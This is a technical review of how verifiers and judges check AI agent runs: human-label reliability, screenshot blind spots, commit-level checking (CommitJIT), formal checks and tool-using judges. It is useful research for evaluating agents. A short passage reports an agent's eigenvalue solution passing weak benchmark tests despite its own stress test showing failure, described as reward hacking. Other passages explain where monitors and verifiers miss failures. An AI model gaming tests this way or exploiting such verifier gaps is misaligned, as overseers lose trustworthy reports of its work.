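The Browserbase annotators first judged each run with access to the task, the criteria and the run itself. They then read the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons, and could revise their judgements. They changed 34 outcome judgements (16.6%). Of these changes, 31 were from success to failure, which brought the annotators into agreement with the verifier, and only one went against its verdict.

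The Online-Mind2Web error rates in the comparison of judges use the labels from the second stage. The verifier looks quite different when its verdicts are compared with the original labels:

| | Before reading the verdict | After reading the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs (calculated) | about 30 | about 17 |
| False acceptance | 5% | 4% |
| False rejection | 62% | 35% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.39 | 0.63 |

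Cohen's κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A verifier that rejected all 106 runs would agree with 84% of the second-stage labels, but its κ would be 0.

By these figures, the verifier accepted about 15 runs, and about 11 of them were successes under either set of labels, so its false acceptance rate barely changed. But the number of successes it missed fell from about 19 to 6, because the annotators relabelled the others as failures. The false rejection rate of about 0.3 on Online-Mind2Web depends on accepting those new labels.

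Many of the changes look like real corrections. One annotator described a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several requirements. The agent had set the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result until they saw in the verifier's output that the list included a cheaper car. In another run, an agent found the maps the user wanted but left them out of its answer. In a third, the annotator had assumed that a parcel shop offered the usual services, although no screenshot showed them.

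Annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. The experiment can't separate deference from correction, because nobody gave them wrong verdicts with plausible reasons to see how many they would accept. The verifier's false acceptance rate against the second-stage labels may be a sign of deference. It was 4% for the verdicts the annotators had apparently read and 8% averaged over three repetitions. This would happen if the labels had moved towards the verdicts the annotators saw, but the difference is only about three runs and could be chance.

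A cleaner method would be to show every disputed run to a new annotator, with the arguments for success and for failure side by side, without saying which came from the verifier.

The relabelling can't explain the Universal Verifier's lower false acceptance rate. Even if the original WebVoyager and WebJudge evaluators had accepted all 13 runs relabelled from success to failure, they would still have wrongly accepted about 53% and 30% of the failures, respectively, under the original labels.

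Before the annotators read the verifier's verdicts, its agreement with them fell clearly short of their agreement with each other. κ was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators' combined labels, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. The Microsoft team reports that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, but this is true only of the second-stage labels, which the annotators gave after reading the verdicts.

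### Why labels limit what a test can show

Two annotators agreed on the outcome of only about 80% of the runs before reading the verdict. Some disagreement comes from missed details, and some from ambiguity in the task. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant booking through Resy, and the agent might book the same table through OpenTable. The Microsoft team's guidelines count this as a success unless the user insisted on Resy, because the main aim was to get a table. Someone who takes the instruction literally would count it as a failure.

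Clearer rules should improve agreement. *Emergence WebVoyager*, a revised version of the benchmark, standardised task descriptions and annotator instructions and reached 95.9% agreement. The runs were different, so the gap from 80% can't be attributed to the rules alone. Per-step conditions can also be more specific than whole tasks. For example, "a table is booked on Resy" leaves less room for interpretation than "the user's goal is achieved".

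Expert labels contain errors too. An expert on the Microsoft team reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled as successes and disputed 8 of them, including one in which the annotators had accepted a phone screenshot as a desktop one. The team calls this a false positive rate of 0.27, but it is a share of accepted runs, not failed ones, so it means the human labels had a precision of about 73% in the sample. The sample is small. One person judged it by the team's own guidelines, so some of the eight disputes may be disagreements about the rules.

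Errors in labels can make a verifier look worse than it is. Let ε be the share of runs labelled as failures that really succeeded, and let *a* and *r* be the verifier's true error rates. If the verifier's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, then

measured false acceptance = (1 − ε)*a* + ε(1 − *r*)

Suppose a verifier never accepts a failure but rejects 30% of successes, and 5% of the labelled failures are really successes. Its measured false acceptance rate would be 3.5%, even though its true rate is zero.

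Label errors can also make a verifier look better than it is. If the annotators and the verifier both accept the phone screenshot, the verifier's acceptance counts as correct. Suppose a verifier accepted exactly the 356 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts labelled as successes. Its measured false acceptance rate would be zero and its measured precision would be 100%. But if 27% of those labels were wrong, its true precision would be 73%, and it would have accepted about 9% of the runs that really failed.

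A measured false positive rate of zero therefore means only that the verifier accepted nothing the annotators rejected. Showing that the verifier is sounder than the labels would require better evidence about the disputed runs, and that evidence would become the new labels. Disputed labels are easier to check when they come with reasons. *AgentProofBench* links each false acceptance to the condition that the final state violated, so anyone can check the label.

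The same problem arises when a verifier becomes the reference for other judges. The Microsoft team used the Universal Verifier to rescore almost 3,000 runs from three benchmarks. The success rate of a GPT-5-based agent on Online-Mind2Web fell from 62.0% under the benchmark's own judge to 48.6%. The team attributes the difference mainly to the older judge's leniency, but a verifier that rejects many successes would also lower the score. With the error rates measured on the 106 labelled runs, a score of 48.6% would correspond to a true success rate of about 67%, higher than the older judge's figure.

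That correction assumes the error rates stay the same when the agent changes, which is clearly not always true. The Universal Verifier accepted 71.0% of the same agent's runs on WebVoyager, but if it had rejected 31% of successes there too, it would have accepted at most 69%, even if every run had succeeded. So neither the rescored nor the corrected results can replace labels for the new agent's runs.

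Even careful human annotators can't detect an error that leaves no trace in the evidence they are given. The Browserbase annotators worked from the same actions and screenshots as the verifier, so a convincing page could mislead both. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) demonstrates this danger with a benchmark's own scoring program. The researchers submitted a file of 2,345 invented records with the right format and plausible values, then a file of the correct records for the same task. The program scored both at 0.987. Only a comparison with the correct records showed that every entry in the first file was invented.

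## What a screenshot cannot show: checking saved records

In desktop tasks, a per-step verifier usually receives two screenshots, one from before the action and one from after. Comparing them shows what changed on the screen, so the verifier is less likely to credit the action with something that was already there. But the comparison doesn't show what the application has saved.

### Instructions for comparing two screenshots

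The published instructions for the step verifier in *EchoPath* list several things it must not treat as evidence of success, including an icon in the Dock, the state of the menu bar, the fact that a program is running, and an assumption about which text field has keyboard focus. For edits to exact text, the verifier must find the requested words on the screen and also check for extra or missing characters, doubled braces, leftover text, and the marker that many editors display when a file has unsaved changes.

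Of the verifier's four statuses, only "succeeded" would justify a certified state. If the agent tries to save a file and a Save dialog opens, the status is "progressed", because the dialog is evidence that the agent chose Save but not that the file exists. The status is "pending" while the screen is still changing, and "blocked" if the screen hasn't changed or shows an error message.

*EchoPath* gives no error rate for this verifier, but it does report one for a related check, in which a program compares images to decide whether the current screen is a suitable starting point for a stored procedure. The program accepted 49 of 50 suitable screens but also 11 of 50 unsuitable ones, most of which should have come from a different application. This 22% false acceptance rate is for single checks made before a procedure starts rather than after an action.

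The verifier in *OS-Themis* can answer "success", "failure" or "uncertain". If the evidence is off screen, covered or too blurred to read, it must answer "uncertain" and describe what proof is missing. A second model, which judges the whole run, treats an uncertain verdict as a possible failure unless the history clearly shows the goal is safe. This rule makes sense at the end of a run, but a per-step verifier has no later history to consult, so the agent would have to look for the missing proof or leave the condition uncertified.

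A check that looks strict can still be wrong, as one published example shows. The task was to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note in Markor, a text editor for phones. The agent typed "Hello, world!" with a lowercase "w" and stopped without saving. The verifier passed all four steps it checked, and its notes described the capitalization as proper.

The condition was already wrong when the verifier received it. Another model had written it after reading the agent's history and had copied the agent's mistake, requiring the exact string "Hello, world!". Writing conditions before the agent acts, as Jeong and colleagues do, prevents this copying, but it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the unsaved file, because all four conditions described the screen. In the full system, a reviewing model detected both problems, and the judge then rejected the run.

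The published precision and recall figures make it possible to calculate how each part of the system affects errors. These rates are for verdicts on 1,409 whole runs, with Qwen3-VL-235B as the model:

| Version of the system | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6% | 18% |
| No written condition for each step | 16% | 10% |
| No step verifier | 26% | 10% |
| Run accepted only if every checked step passes | 1% | 95% |

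Step checks and explicit conditions both prevent many false acceptances. The last row shows why the system also needs a judge for the whole run. With about seven checked steps in an average run, almost every successful run had at least one that didn't pass. Some of those verdicts were probably correct, since an agent can click the wrong button, notice the mistake and recover.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of checks. A small classifier reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions and predicts when the agent has reached a milestone. A stronger model then compares the current screenshot with the one from the last verified milestone, and judges whether the agent is plausibly advancing and whether the screen matches the intended result. If the check passes, the next check uses the current screenshot as its reference,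 so a false acceptance would give it a wrong starting point. The classifier missed about 35% of the milestones that a larger model had labelled. Wei and colleagues report good task success at a lower cost, but not how often the milestone verdicts were right.

### When the deciding fact is off the screen

Whether a note was saved is one of several facts that may not appear in the current window. Abrich lists others: the contents of an unopened tab in a patient's record, a closed mail folder, a configuration file, or a change made by another worker at the same time. *Screenshots Are Not State* explains, in the second of its two propositions, why a better judge of the image can't solve this problem.

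Let *Y* record whether the condition is true, *S* what is visible in the current window, and *O* the screenshot. If the deciding fact is elsewhere, then

I(*Y*; *O* | *S*) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that if you already know what is visible in the window, an image of the window tells you nothing more about whether the condition is true. It follows that, for any verdict based only on that image,

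P(accept and condition false | *S*) = P(accept | *S*) × P(condition false | *S*)

Suppose 1,000 attempts to save an order all end on identical pages that read "Changes saved", but only 970 of the changes reached the database. A verifier that accepts all 1,000 has a precision of 97%. If it accepts a random half, it will certify about 485 true conditions and 15 false ones, so its precision will still be about 97%. Within this group, *a* = 1 − *r*, and the formula for certificate precision reduces to *p*, the share of conditions that were true. A larger model, longer reasoning or a majority vote may change how many certificates the verifier issues, but cannot make them more reliable.

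Screenshots are still useful, because the proposition applies only to cases that look the same. Saves fail more often when the page shows an error message than when it shows "Changes saved", so a verifier that distinguishes the two pages will have better precision overall. The result also follows almost directly from its assumption, and its practical importance depends on how often the screen doesn't show the fact that determines whether a step succeeded.

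Abrich tested this on 120 desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5 on OSWorld tasks, 57 of which had failed silently. A local model with 4 billion parameters judged single screenshots and achieved an AUROC of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. Under the proposition, a score near chance would be expected if most of the failures were invisible. But a weak model could also score near chance on plainly visible failures, and this one had been trained on artificial web forms.

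A follow-up suggests that both explanations are partly right. Abrich trained the model on pairs of screenshots from the start and end of runs in six applications. On 160 runs in four other applications, the AUROC rose from 0.627 to 0.791. The gain was largest in GIMP, an image editor, where the result is usually on the screen. At a setting that rejected 6.9% of clean runs, the model still accepted 47.9% of failures. Abrich attributes the remaining failures, about 45% of the total, to files, mail folders and settings that the screenshots don't show.

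When everything needed is on the screen, a better model can be enough. Another of Abrich's tests had 25 tasks, each with a single button on one screen. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 3, and the newer GPT-6.1 Terra completed all 25 with no extra verification.

### Checking only the actions that save or send

Abrich's remedy is CommitJIT, a program that wraps an existing agent. It lets the agent read, scroll and navigate without visual checks, and focuses on *commits*, the actions that save a record, send a message or otherwise change something outside the screen.

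The first proposition gives the reason for not checking everything. If a verifier wrongly vetoes each harmless step with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong veto in *T* steps is at least

1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

If each check has a 5% chance (ε) of rejecting a correct step, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection over 25 steps is 72%. A typical office task has only one to three commits, and checking just two commits at the same error rate lowers that chance to just under 10%. This calculation doesn't apply to false acceptances.

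Abrich argues that checking only commits misses no errors in the stored data, since nothing else can change it. This is true if the software recognises every commit, including those made when an application saves as the user types or marks an opened message as read. The argument also doesn't cover errors that never reach a record. If an agent misreads a price and reports it to the user, there is no saved record to check. CommitJIT therefore can't replace the hop checks in HotpotQA or certify that a list contains every matching deodorant.

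Before a commit, CommitJIT checks by program that names, numbers and dates match the documents supplied for the task, and that the action follows any rules it has been given. It then logs the action as pending and lets it proceed. Afterwards it tries to confirm the result at one of four levels:

1. On the same page, it checks that the form is no longer in editing mode, that there is no error message, and that the saved values or a confirmation number are visible.
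2. It reopens the record and compares the stored values with the intended ones.
3. It reads the record in a separate, read-only browser session.
4. It queries the underlying database or files, and compares the number of records and their contents before and after.

The first level works even in software where reloading a page could submit the form again, but it depends on what one page displays, so the second proposition applies to it. The other levels add new evidence. CommitJIT labels each run with the weakest level it used, so someone reading the record can tell a confirmation message from a database check. It never labels a run as verified from pixels alone.

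Reading a record back can also produce a superficial match. If an agent types $5000 instead of $500, a simple text search for "$500" will still find a match in the saved record. CommitJIT filters out such partial matches. It also ignores hidden form fields, comments and scripts, which can contain the value even when the visible record doesn't. It finds the record by its identifier, so the right amount in a neighbouring record doesn't count. Page content may also come from someone who wants the check to pass, which makes it weaker evidence than a value read directly from the database.

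If the stored values are wrong, CommitJIT gives the agent the exact differences and allows up to two repairs. If the result is still uncertain, CommitJIT abstains and refers the case to a person.

A check of saved records has to look in the right place. In one test of 24 runs on health-administration tasks, reloading a single tab reduced the share of runs with silent errors from 70.8% to 45.8%, but it also wrongly stopped five successful runs that involved several tabs. After Abrich added a record of what the agent had done across tabs, more of the successful runs passed.

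### Fewer silent errors, and sometimes fewer completions

A system can eliminate silent errors by refusing to certify anything. Abrich therefore reports them together with *verified completion*, the share of all tasks that were both properly done and certified by the system. Both are rates for whole runs. In this table, the first number in each pair is for the agent alone and the second for the agent with CommitJIT. The precision figures are calculated from the published counts.

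| Task set | Runs | Silent errors | Verified completions | Certificate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthAdminBench, selected tasks | 52 | 61.5% → 1.9% | 38.5% → 11.5% | 38% → 86% |
| HealthAdminBench, all tasks | 135 | 32.6% → 17.8% | 6.7% → 3.7% | 17% → 17% |
| ERPBench (business software) | 16 | 31.3% → 0% | 68.8% → 81.3% | 69% → 100% |
| OS-Harm (desktop misbehaviour) | 20 | 35.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 63% → 92% |
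| MedHarnessBench (clinical work) | 12 | 91.7% → 0% | 8.3% → 0% | 8% → no certificates |

When the agent runs alone, its own claim to have finished counts as the certificate. The comparison therefore tests whether CommitJIT is better than accepting that claim, not whether it is better than another verifier.

On the 52 selected HealthAdminBench runs, CommitJIT issued seven certificates, six of them correct. It sent the other 45 runs to a person, although 17 of those had been completed properly. Its false positive rate was therefore 3% (1 of 29 failed runs), and its false negative rate was 74% (17 of 23 successful runs). This trade-off may be reasonable for medical records, where an unnoticed mistake can do much more harm than taking a few seconds of someone's time. But a clinic would still need people to check 87% of the runs.

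The results were less favourable on the full HealthAdminBench set, where CommitJIT cut both silent errors and correct certificates by almost half, and certificate precision stayed at 17%. It certified fewer runs but was no better at choosing which ones to certify. CommitJIT had no information about the clinics' own rules in this test, so reading records back couldn't reveal that a record broke one of them. Examples helped on a separate set of 50 insurance appeals, where ten demonstrations of the correct procedure reduced silent errors from 62% to 2%, though verified completions also fell from 38% to 20%.

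ERPBench is the most encouraging case because silent errors disappeared while completions rose. All 13 runs that CommitJIT certified had succeeded, and the 3 it left uncertified had failed. With only 16 tasks, however, chance remains a plausible explanation. Completions rose by only two tasks. Five tasks changed from a silent error to another outcome, and none changed in the opposite direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

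In MedHarnessBench, CommitJIT avoided errors by abstaining on all 12 runs. An earlier version of the software had wrongly certified all 12. Reading a record back can confirm that the agent saved a clinical note, but not that the advice in it is right.

Checks based on pixels produced many false rejections. In 105 runs on a remotely operated Windows computer, CommitJIT never saved to the wrong record, but it stopped 40 runs unnecessarily. Some of these stops came from shifts of one or two pixels, and others from a blinking cursor or an image that hadn't finished loading.

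There is also little direct evidence that a critic catches more failures by checking only commits than by checking every step. On eight online-shop administration tasks, a step-by-step critic left three silent errors and made 59 model calls, while a commit-only version left one and made 11 calls. Checking only commits clearly saved calls, but the error counts differ by only two runs, and the agent completed none of the tasks in either version.

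Abrich is the founder and chief executive of the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services built on it. Abrich discloses this in the paper, reports unfavourable results and lists the result files behind each claim. Independent tests would still be valuable, especially because some of the software's checks changed during testing. For one set of 12 tasks, Abrich changed the read-back code after seeing runs on those tasks.

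### The retracted duplicate-record result

In an experiment reported in the first version of the paper, Abrich had agents enter a batch of records and deliberately crashed each agent after the first record. After restarting, ordinary agents entered that record again in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another, but this happened in none of the runs with CommitJIT.

The second version, released in December 2026, retracts this comparison. The ordinary agent had received the page's form controls and links but not its text. It also had no memory of what it had seen, so it often couldn't tell that the first record was already there. In a new test, Abrich gave every agent the same page text and a place to keep notes, though the crash erased those notes. All 32 runs finished without duplicates, with or without CommitJIT. In every run of the ordinary agent, the saved record appeared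 in the page text before the agent saved anything else.

CommitJIT still reduced model calls from 280 to 100. It no longer had an advantage in preventing duplicates, although zero duplicates in 32 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Six things changed between the two tests, so the page text may not fully explain the difference.

When testing verifiers, it is easy to mistakenly give one system more of the page than another. The test then partly measures the difference in access.

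In a related test, sessions expired, an extra login step appeared, or the server's reply went missing. The ordinary agent created duplicates in 9 of 48 runs, and CommitJIT created none. In all nine runs, the duplicates came from missing replies. Reading the current page may not be enough in that case, because the change can arrive after the agent has looked. Abrich has not yet repeated this test with the page text included.

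### When the tool's reply is wrong or missing

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) studies the same problem for agents that call software tools instead of clicking on a screen. Suppose an agent sends an order, the server records it, and the reply gets lost. The agent receives a timeout, just as it would if the server had never recorded the order. Trying again is right if the order wasn't recorded, but may buy the goods twice if it was. As with Abrich's identical screens, a better model can guess which case is more likely but can't guarantee the right choice.

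When a screenshot doesn't show whether an action worked, the tool can help in two ways. It can let the agent look up what actually happened, or it can make the action safe to repeat. For example, if each order has a unique number that the server will process only once, the agent can resend the order without first certifying whether the original attempt worked.

To measure these effects, Wang ran matched pairs of tests. Both runs in a pair had the same task, starting data, deliberately introduced fault and language model. They differed only in what the tool allowed the agent to do or find out. This avoids the main weakness of Abrich's original crash test, where the agent with CommitJIT had several advantages at once.

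In the verification test, the tool's reply could be wrong in either direction. It might report success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. In one half of each pair, the agent could check the real outcome before making its final claim. Across 144 pairs, this reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.1 to 37.5. The benefit depended heavily on the model:

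| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol received the additional evidence and could use it, but Wang found that the model gained nothing because its final reports were already more cautious and avoided the false claims the test was designed to produce. Such caution doesn't replace checking, because when an agent reports that the outcome is unknown, the user still has to find out whether the order went through.

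Checking helped more when a task had only partly succeeded and the reply exaggerated the result. Incorrect final claims fell by 51.9 points in that test, which had only 27 pairs. These figures all describe claims at the end of a run, not verdicts on individual steps. Wang introduced the faults on purpose, so the reductions don't show how often such errors would occur in ordinary use.

The second remedy, tools that made repeated requests safe, reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 points across 72 pairs with lost replies, though the benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test with a permanent database, the ordinary tools produced nine duplicates and the safer ones none.

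## Verifiers that run a program or gather their own evidence

Designers have tried two ways to improve on a model that judges whatever page it is given. The first uses a program to check any condition that can be stated exactly, as the State-Centric Decision Process does for hotel prices in TravelPlanner. The second lets the verifier open files, menus and web pages itself. Being able to look up what happened helps only if the verifier looks up the right information and interprets it correctly.

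### Sorting conditions between Lean, Python and a model

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use programs for agents that follow a *workflow*, a written list of steps with instructions. A language model reads the instructions and writes down what must be true before and after each step. After a run, the software normally sends each condition to one of three checkers:

- Lean, the language for computer-checked mathematics, evaluates conditions that have an exact definition, such as "this text is a valid list with these fields".
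- Python programs handle conditions outside Lean's reach, such as whether a web address responds.
- A language model judges conditions that exist only in ordinary language, such as whether a run contains enough evidence that a bug fix is comprehensive.

In the 12 workflows that the team tested, programs could check 1,302 of 1,460 conditions, or 89%. That share is a poor measure of how much of a run the programs test. In one example, an agent has to verify its repair of a bug in Django, a web framework. Four of the verification step's five conditions are markers that describe the step's role in the plan, and the software can't test them against a run. The fifth requires the agent's evidence of verification to be a non-empty string.

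Lean correctly accepted the fifth condition because the agent had written something, but two tests were still failing. The software rejected the step only because it also had the test results and a model judge to read them.

Lean also checks the workflow before the agent starts, by proving that earlier steps establish whatever later steps need. In one faulty workflow, Lean found that a step expected passages with page numbers, but the step before it produced snippets with sources. These proofs assume that if a step begins with its preconditions true, the model can carry it out so that its postconditions hold, an assumption called *LLMExec*. A per-step verifier is supposed to check exactly this, so the proofs can't replace one.

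The check finds badly built workflows. Averaged over five models, agents solved 58.3% of 50 hard programming tasks with workflows that passed the check and 43.5% with workflows that failed it. But these are success rates for whole runs, and agents still failed on more than 40% of tasks with workflows that passed.

### The least reliable premise

Suppose a proof relies on ten conditions. Exact programs establish nine of them, and a model judge accepts the tenth. If only 80% of that judge's acceptances are true, the proof supports its conclusion at most 80% of the time, because

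P(all conditions true) ≤ the smallest P(condition true)

The conclusion could still be true, but the proof would not be the reason to believe it. Making the other nine checks more rigorous doesn't raise the limit.

The conditions are another weak point because a language model writes them. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 1,460 by hand and found 36 errors (about 2.5%), all of which made a condition too easy to satisfy. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed, but that result applies to plans. When software checks a run, a failed step can meet a condition that is too lenient.

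### Checking commands against an incomplete list

An exact comparison also requires a complete reference. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks whether shell commands, the typed instructions an agent gives to an operating system, are valid before they run. The program checks the syntax with the shell's own parser, confirms that the named tool is installed, and compares the command's options, or *flags*, with a list extracted from the tool's help text and manual.

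On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. As error rates for single commands, these are *a* = 4.2% and *r* = 10.0%. (Althoubi calls the 10.0% a false positive rate.)

The checks of syntax and tool names caught half of the invalid commands without rejecting any valid ones. All 198 false rejections involved real flags that the program had failed to extract. It extracted no flags for about 9% of the tools, so it let their commands through, including some with invented flags. The incomplete list of flags therefore caused both false rejections and false acceptances, even though every comparison was exact.

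Althoubi cut the false rejection rate to 7.0% by having the program abstain on the most ambiguous type of flag, a single dash followed by several characters. The program still caught 95.8% of the invalid commands. However, none of those commands contained an invented flag of that type, so the test could not have shown any drop in detection caused by abstaining.

Four in five test commands were invalid, a much higher share than in normal use. When Althoubi tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, all were valid. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the original checker would flag about 48 of them along with 95 valid ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. Only about two of the 857 commands it accepted would be invalid.

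The program checks only whether the computer can carry out the command as written, so it would accept a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder or confirms order 4471 instead of 4417.

Programs can make superficial matches too. Althoubi also tested software that edits a file by searching for the code the agent wants to replace. The software never changed the wrong place when it required an exact match and refused to edit if several places matched. Approximate matching, which tolerates small differences, silently changed the wrong place in 2.3% of single edits made after the file had shifted or its indentation had changed. For edits with several parts, the rate was 39%. A stricter version, which required the best match to be clearly better than the second best, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. However, it completed only 51% of the single edits to changed files, compared with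 98% for approximate matching.

### When the formal condition differs from the sentence

Before a program can check a user's sentence, the sentence must be translated into formal conditions. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways this translation can fail. Let *S* be the sentence and φ₁, …, φₙ the conditions. The conditions are too weak if some possible state of the world satisfies every φ while *S* is false, which allows a false acceptance. They are too strict if *S* can be true while some φ fails, which allows a false rejection. The system has a language model look for such states before any check runs, and repairs the conditions if it finds one.

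In one of the team's examples, a benchmark's own tests were too weak. The task asked for a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the matching eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The matrix times the eigenvector had to nearly equal the eigenvalue times the eigenvector. The benchmark's two correctness tests reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so both tried the same single matrix of each size. An agent's solution passed and received full marks.

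The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found a 2×2 matrix for which the solution broke the requirement. The team calls the solution reward hacking, meaning that it scores well without doing the task. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, although the agent's own stress test had reported a failure of this kind before the agent submitted the code. The entries of the failing matrix range from about 0.5 to more than 10²³, and few users would need such a matrix. But the task set no limit on the entries, so the benchmark had certified a weaker property than the task required.

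The same verifier also made the opposite mistake. It rejected a successful video-processing program for using "sys", a standard part of Python, in addition to the three software libraries named in the instructions. The user probably wanted to avoid extra installations, and "sys" needs none. In both examples the computer ran the check without error, so faster or more careful execution would not have helped.

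### VeriCUA's criteria, probe and second judgement

Nobody has written an exact check for most desktop tasks, and the deciding fact may not be on the screen. *VeriCUA* deals with this by training a small model to decide what to look for and when to stop looking. It judges finished runs, and developers can use its verdicts as rewards when they train other agents. Verification works as follows:

1. The trained model, called the Judge, receives the task, the list of actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five criteria and marks each one as a success, a failure or uncertain. Its instructions warn that labels such as "Done" or "clicked Save" in the action list are not evidence by themselves.
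2. If every criterion succeeds or any criterion fails, verification ends. Otherwise a separate model, the Probe, receives the uncertain criteria. It operates the live application for up to 15 actions and records a status and a screenshot for each criterion it can settle.
3. The Judge reads these statuses and screenshots, but not the rest of the Probe's actions, and judges the run again. If something is still uncertain, it can send the Probe back once more.

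The second judgement is not fully independent of the first. Under its instructions, the Judge must keep the Probe's assessment unless a screenshot clearly contradicts it, and must not return to "uncertain" merely because the evidence is limited or ambiguous. If the Probe mistakes a look-alike for success, an ambiguous screenshot isn't enough to reverse the mistake.

Well-chosen criteria save a lot of searching. In a task to disable Presenter Console, the Probe confirmed the setting in two steps when the criterion named the menu containing it, but took nine steps and never found it when the criterion named only the setting. Another task required notes on every slide. GPT-5.4's criterion called for a comparison of all the slides and led to no verdict, whereas the trained Judge's criterion directed the Probe to look for one slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure.

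The VeriCUA team trained the Judge by rewarding correct verdicts and charging for the Probe:

| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An unresolved verdict costs 1.0. Let *p* be the chance that a verdict from the screenshots alone is right, and *q* the chance after probing. If every verdict is resolved, probing has the higher expected reward when

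*q* − 0.3 > 1.7*p* − 0.7

So if probing would make the verdict 90% reliable, the Judge should probe whenever *p* is below about 76%. The rewards weight false acceptances and false rejections equally. A team that needed trustworthy certificates could penalize false acceptances more heavily.

The team measured how often verdicts on whole runs agreed with each benchmark's own script. All the judges in this table used the same Probe on a given benchmark:

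| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with example criteria | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

The improvement on phones is encouraging because the training used only OSWorld tasks. The trained model has just 4 billion parameters and used about half as many Probe tokens as GPT-5.4. The extra evidence from probing clearly matters, since without it the same trained Judge agreed with the OSWorld script on only 74.1% of runs. But on websites, the trained Judge's verdict still differed from the script's on more than a third of runs.

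A log from a later experiment, in which the trained Judge supplied rewards to an agent, gives some indication of how many of the Judge's errors were false acceptances. The Judge disagreed with the script on 18.6% of runs. Its false rejection rate was 4.6%, and 0.4% of verdicts were unresolved. Even if every run had succeeded, false rejections could account for at most 4.6 points of the disagreement, so at least 13% of all runs were false acceptances. The rate *a* must have been higher, because it is calculated over failed runs only. The Judge tried to use the Probe on only 4.3% of runs in that experiment, so nearly all of its verdicts came from the screenshots.

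### Judges with tools and judges that only read

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models as judges with and without tools. Its 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs cover web searches, files, databases and office documents. For all tasks except the searches, the software first replays the agent's actions so that a judge with tools can inspect the final files or application.

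Tools raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models date from 2025. The scores look like a clear win for tools, but the error rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 are less reassuring:

| Type of task | False acceptance: reading only → with tools | False rejection: reading only → with tools |
|---|---|---|
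| Multi-step web search | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Slides | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Text documents | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

The web-search labels are for single items in an answer, and the others are for whole runs. Each office set has only 24 to 42 runs, so the figures in those rows are imprecise.

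Much of the improvement came from accepting more of the successful runs. On file tasks, the judge could open every file and still accepted half of the failed runs. On web searches, tools made false acceptances more common, possibly because a judge without tools rejects claims it can't confirm, while a judge with a browser finds a page that seems to support them. The effect of tools varied by model. With tools, GPT-5 mini's false acceptance rate on spreadsheets fell from 37% to 9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score on file tasks also fell.

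Shi and colleagues examined the errors DeepSeek-V3.2 made as a judge with tools. In 78% to 100% of these errors, depending on the task type, it had called suitable tools but then misread the output or reasoned badly from it. In one run, an agent had to fix a bug in a file of several hundred lines and changed something irrelevant. The judge read the whole file and analysed that change, but didn't check the line that contained the bug.

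In another run, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each outside. The judge compared every file and found the seven remaining copies. It considered both readings of the instruction and accepted the agent's reading as defensible, but the benchmark's script required every copy to move. Many people would agree with the judge, so this false acceptance is partly another mismatch between an instruction and the script that checks it.

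### Checks that others can replay

If models misread evidence, keeping the evidence lets someone else check it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, released in November 2026, divides verification among six model roles. One role turns the task into a list of required conditions without access to the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something it achieved. Others choose a check for each condition, run it on a copy of the finished files, and review whether the check was adequate.

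An ordinary program then computes the verdict, and no model can give a pass directly. The program won't verify a final result that only the agent's log supports. It marks a result as "supported" rather than "verified" if some of the evidence is limited, and treats a crashed check as no evidence. The certificate stores the inputs and outputs of each check, so anyone who doubts the rejection of the eigenvalue program can run that program on the stored matrix.

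Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 command-line tasks, each with five recorded runs, some successful and some failed. The system ranked a successful run first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a scoring verifier that used the same model and about 28 for the best published version of that verifier. The counting is somewhat generous because a task counted as correct even if a successful run only tied for first. The test measured the choice between runs, so it doesn't give a false acceptance rate.

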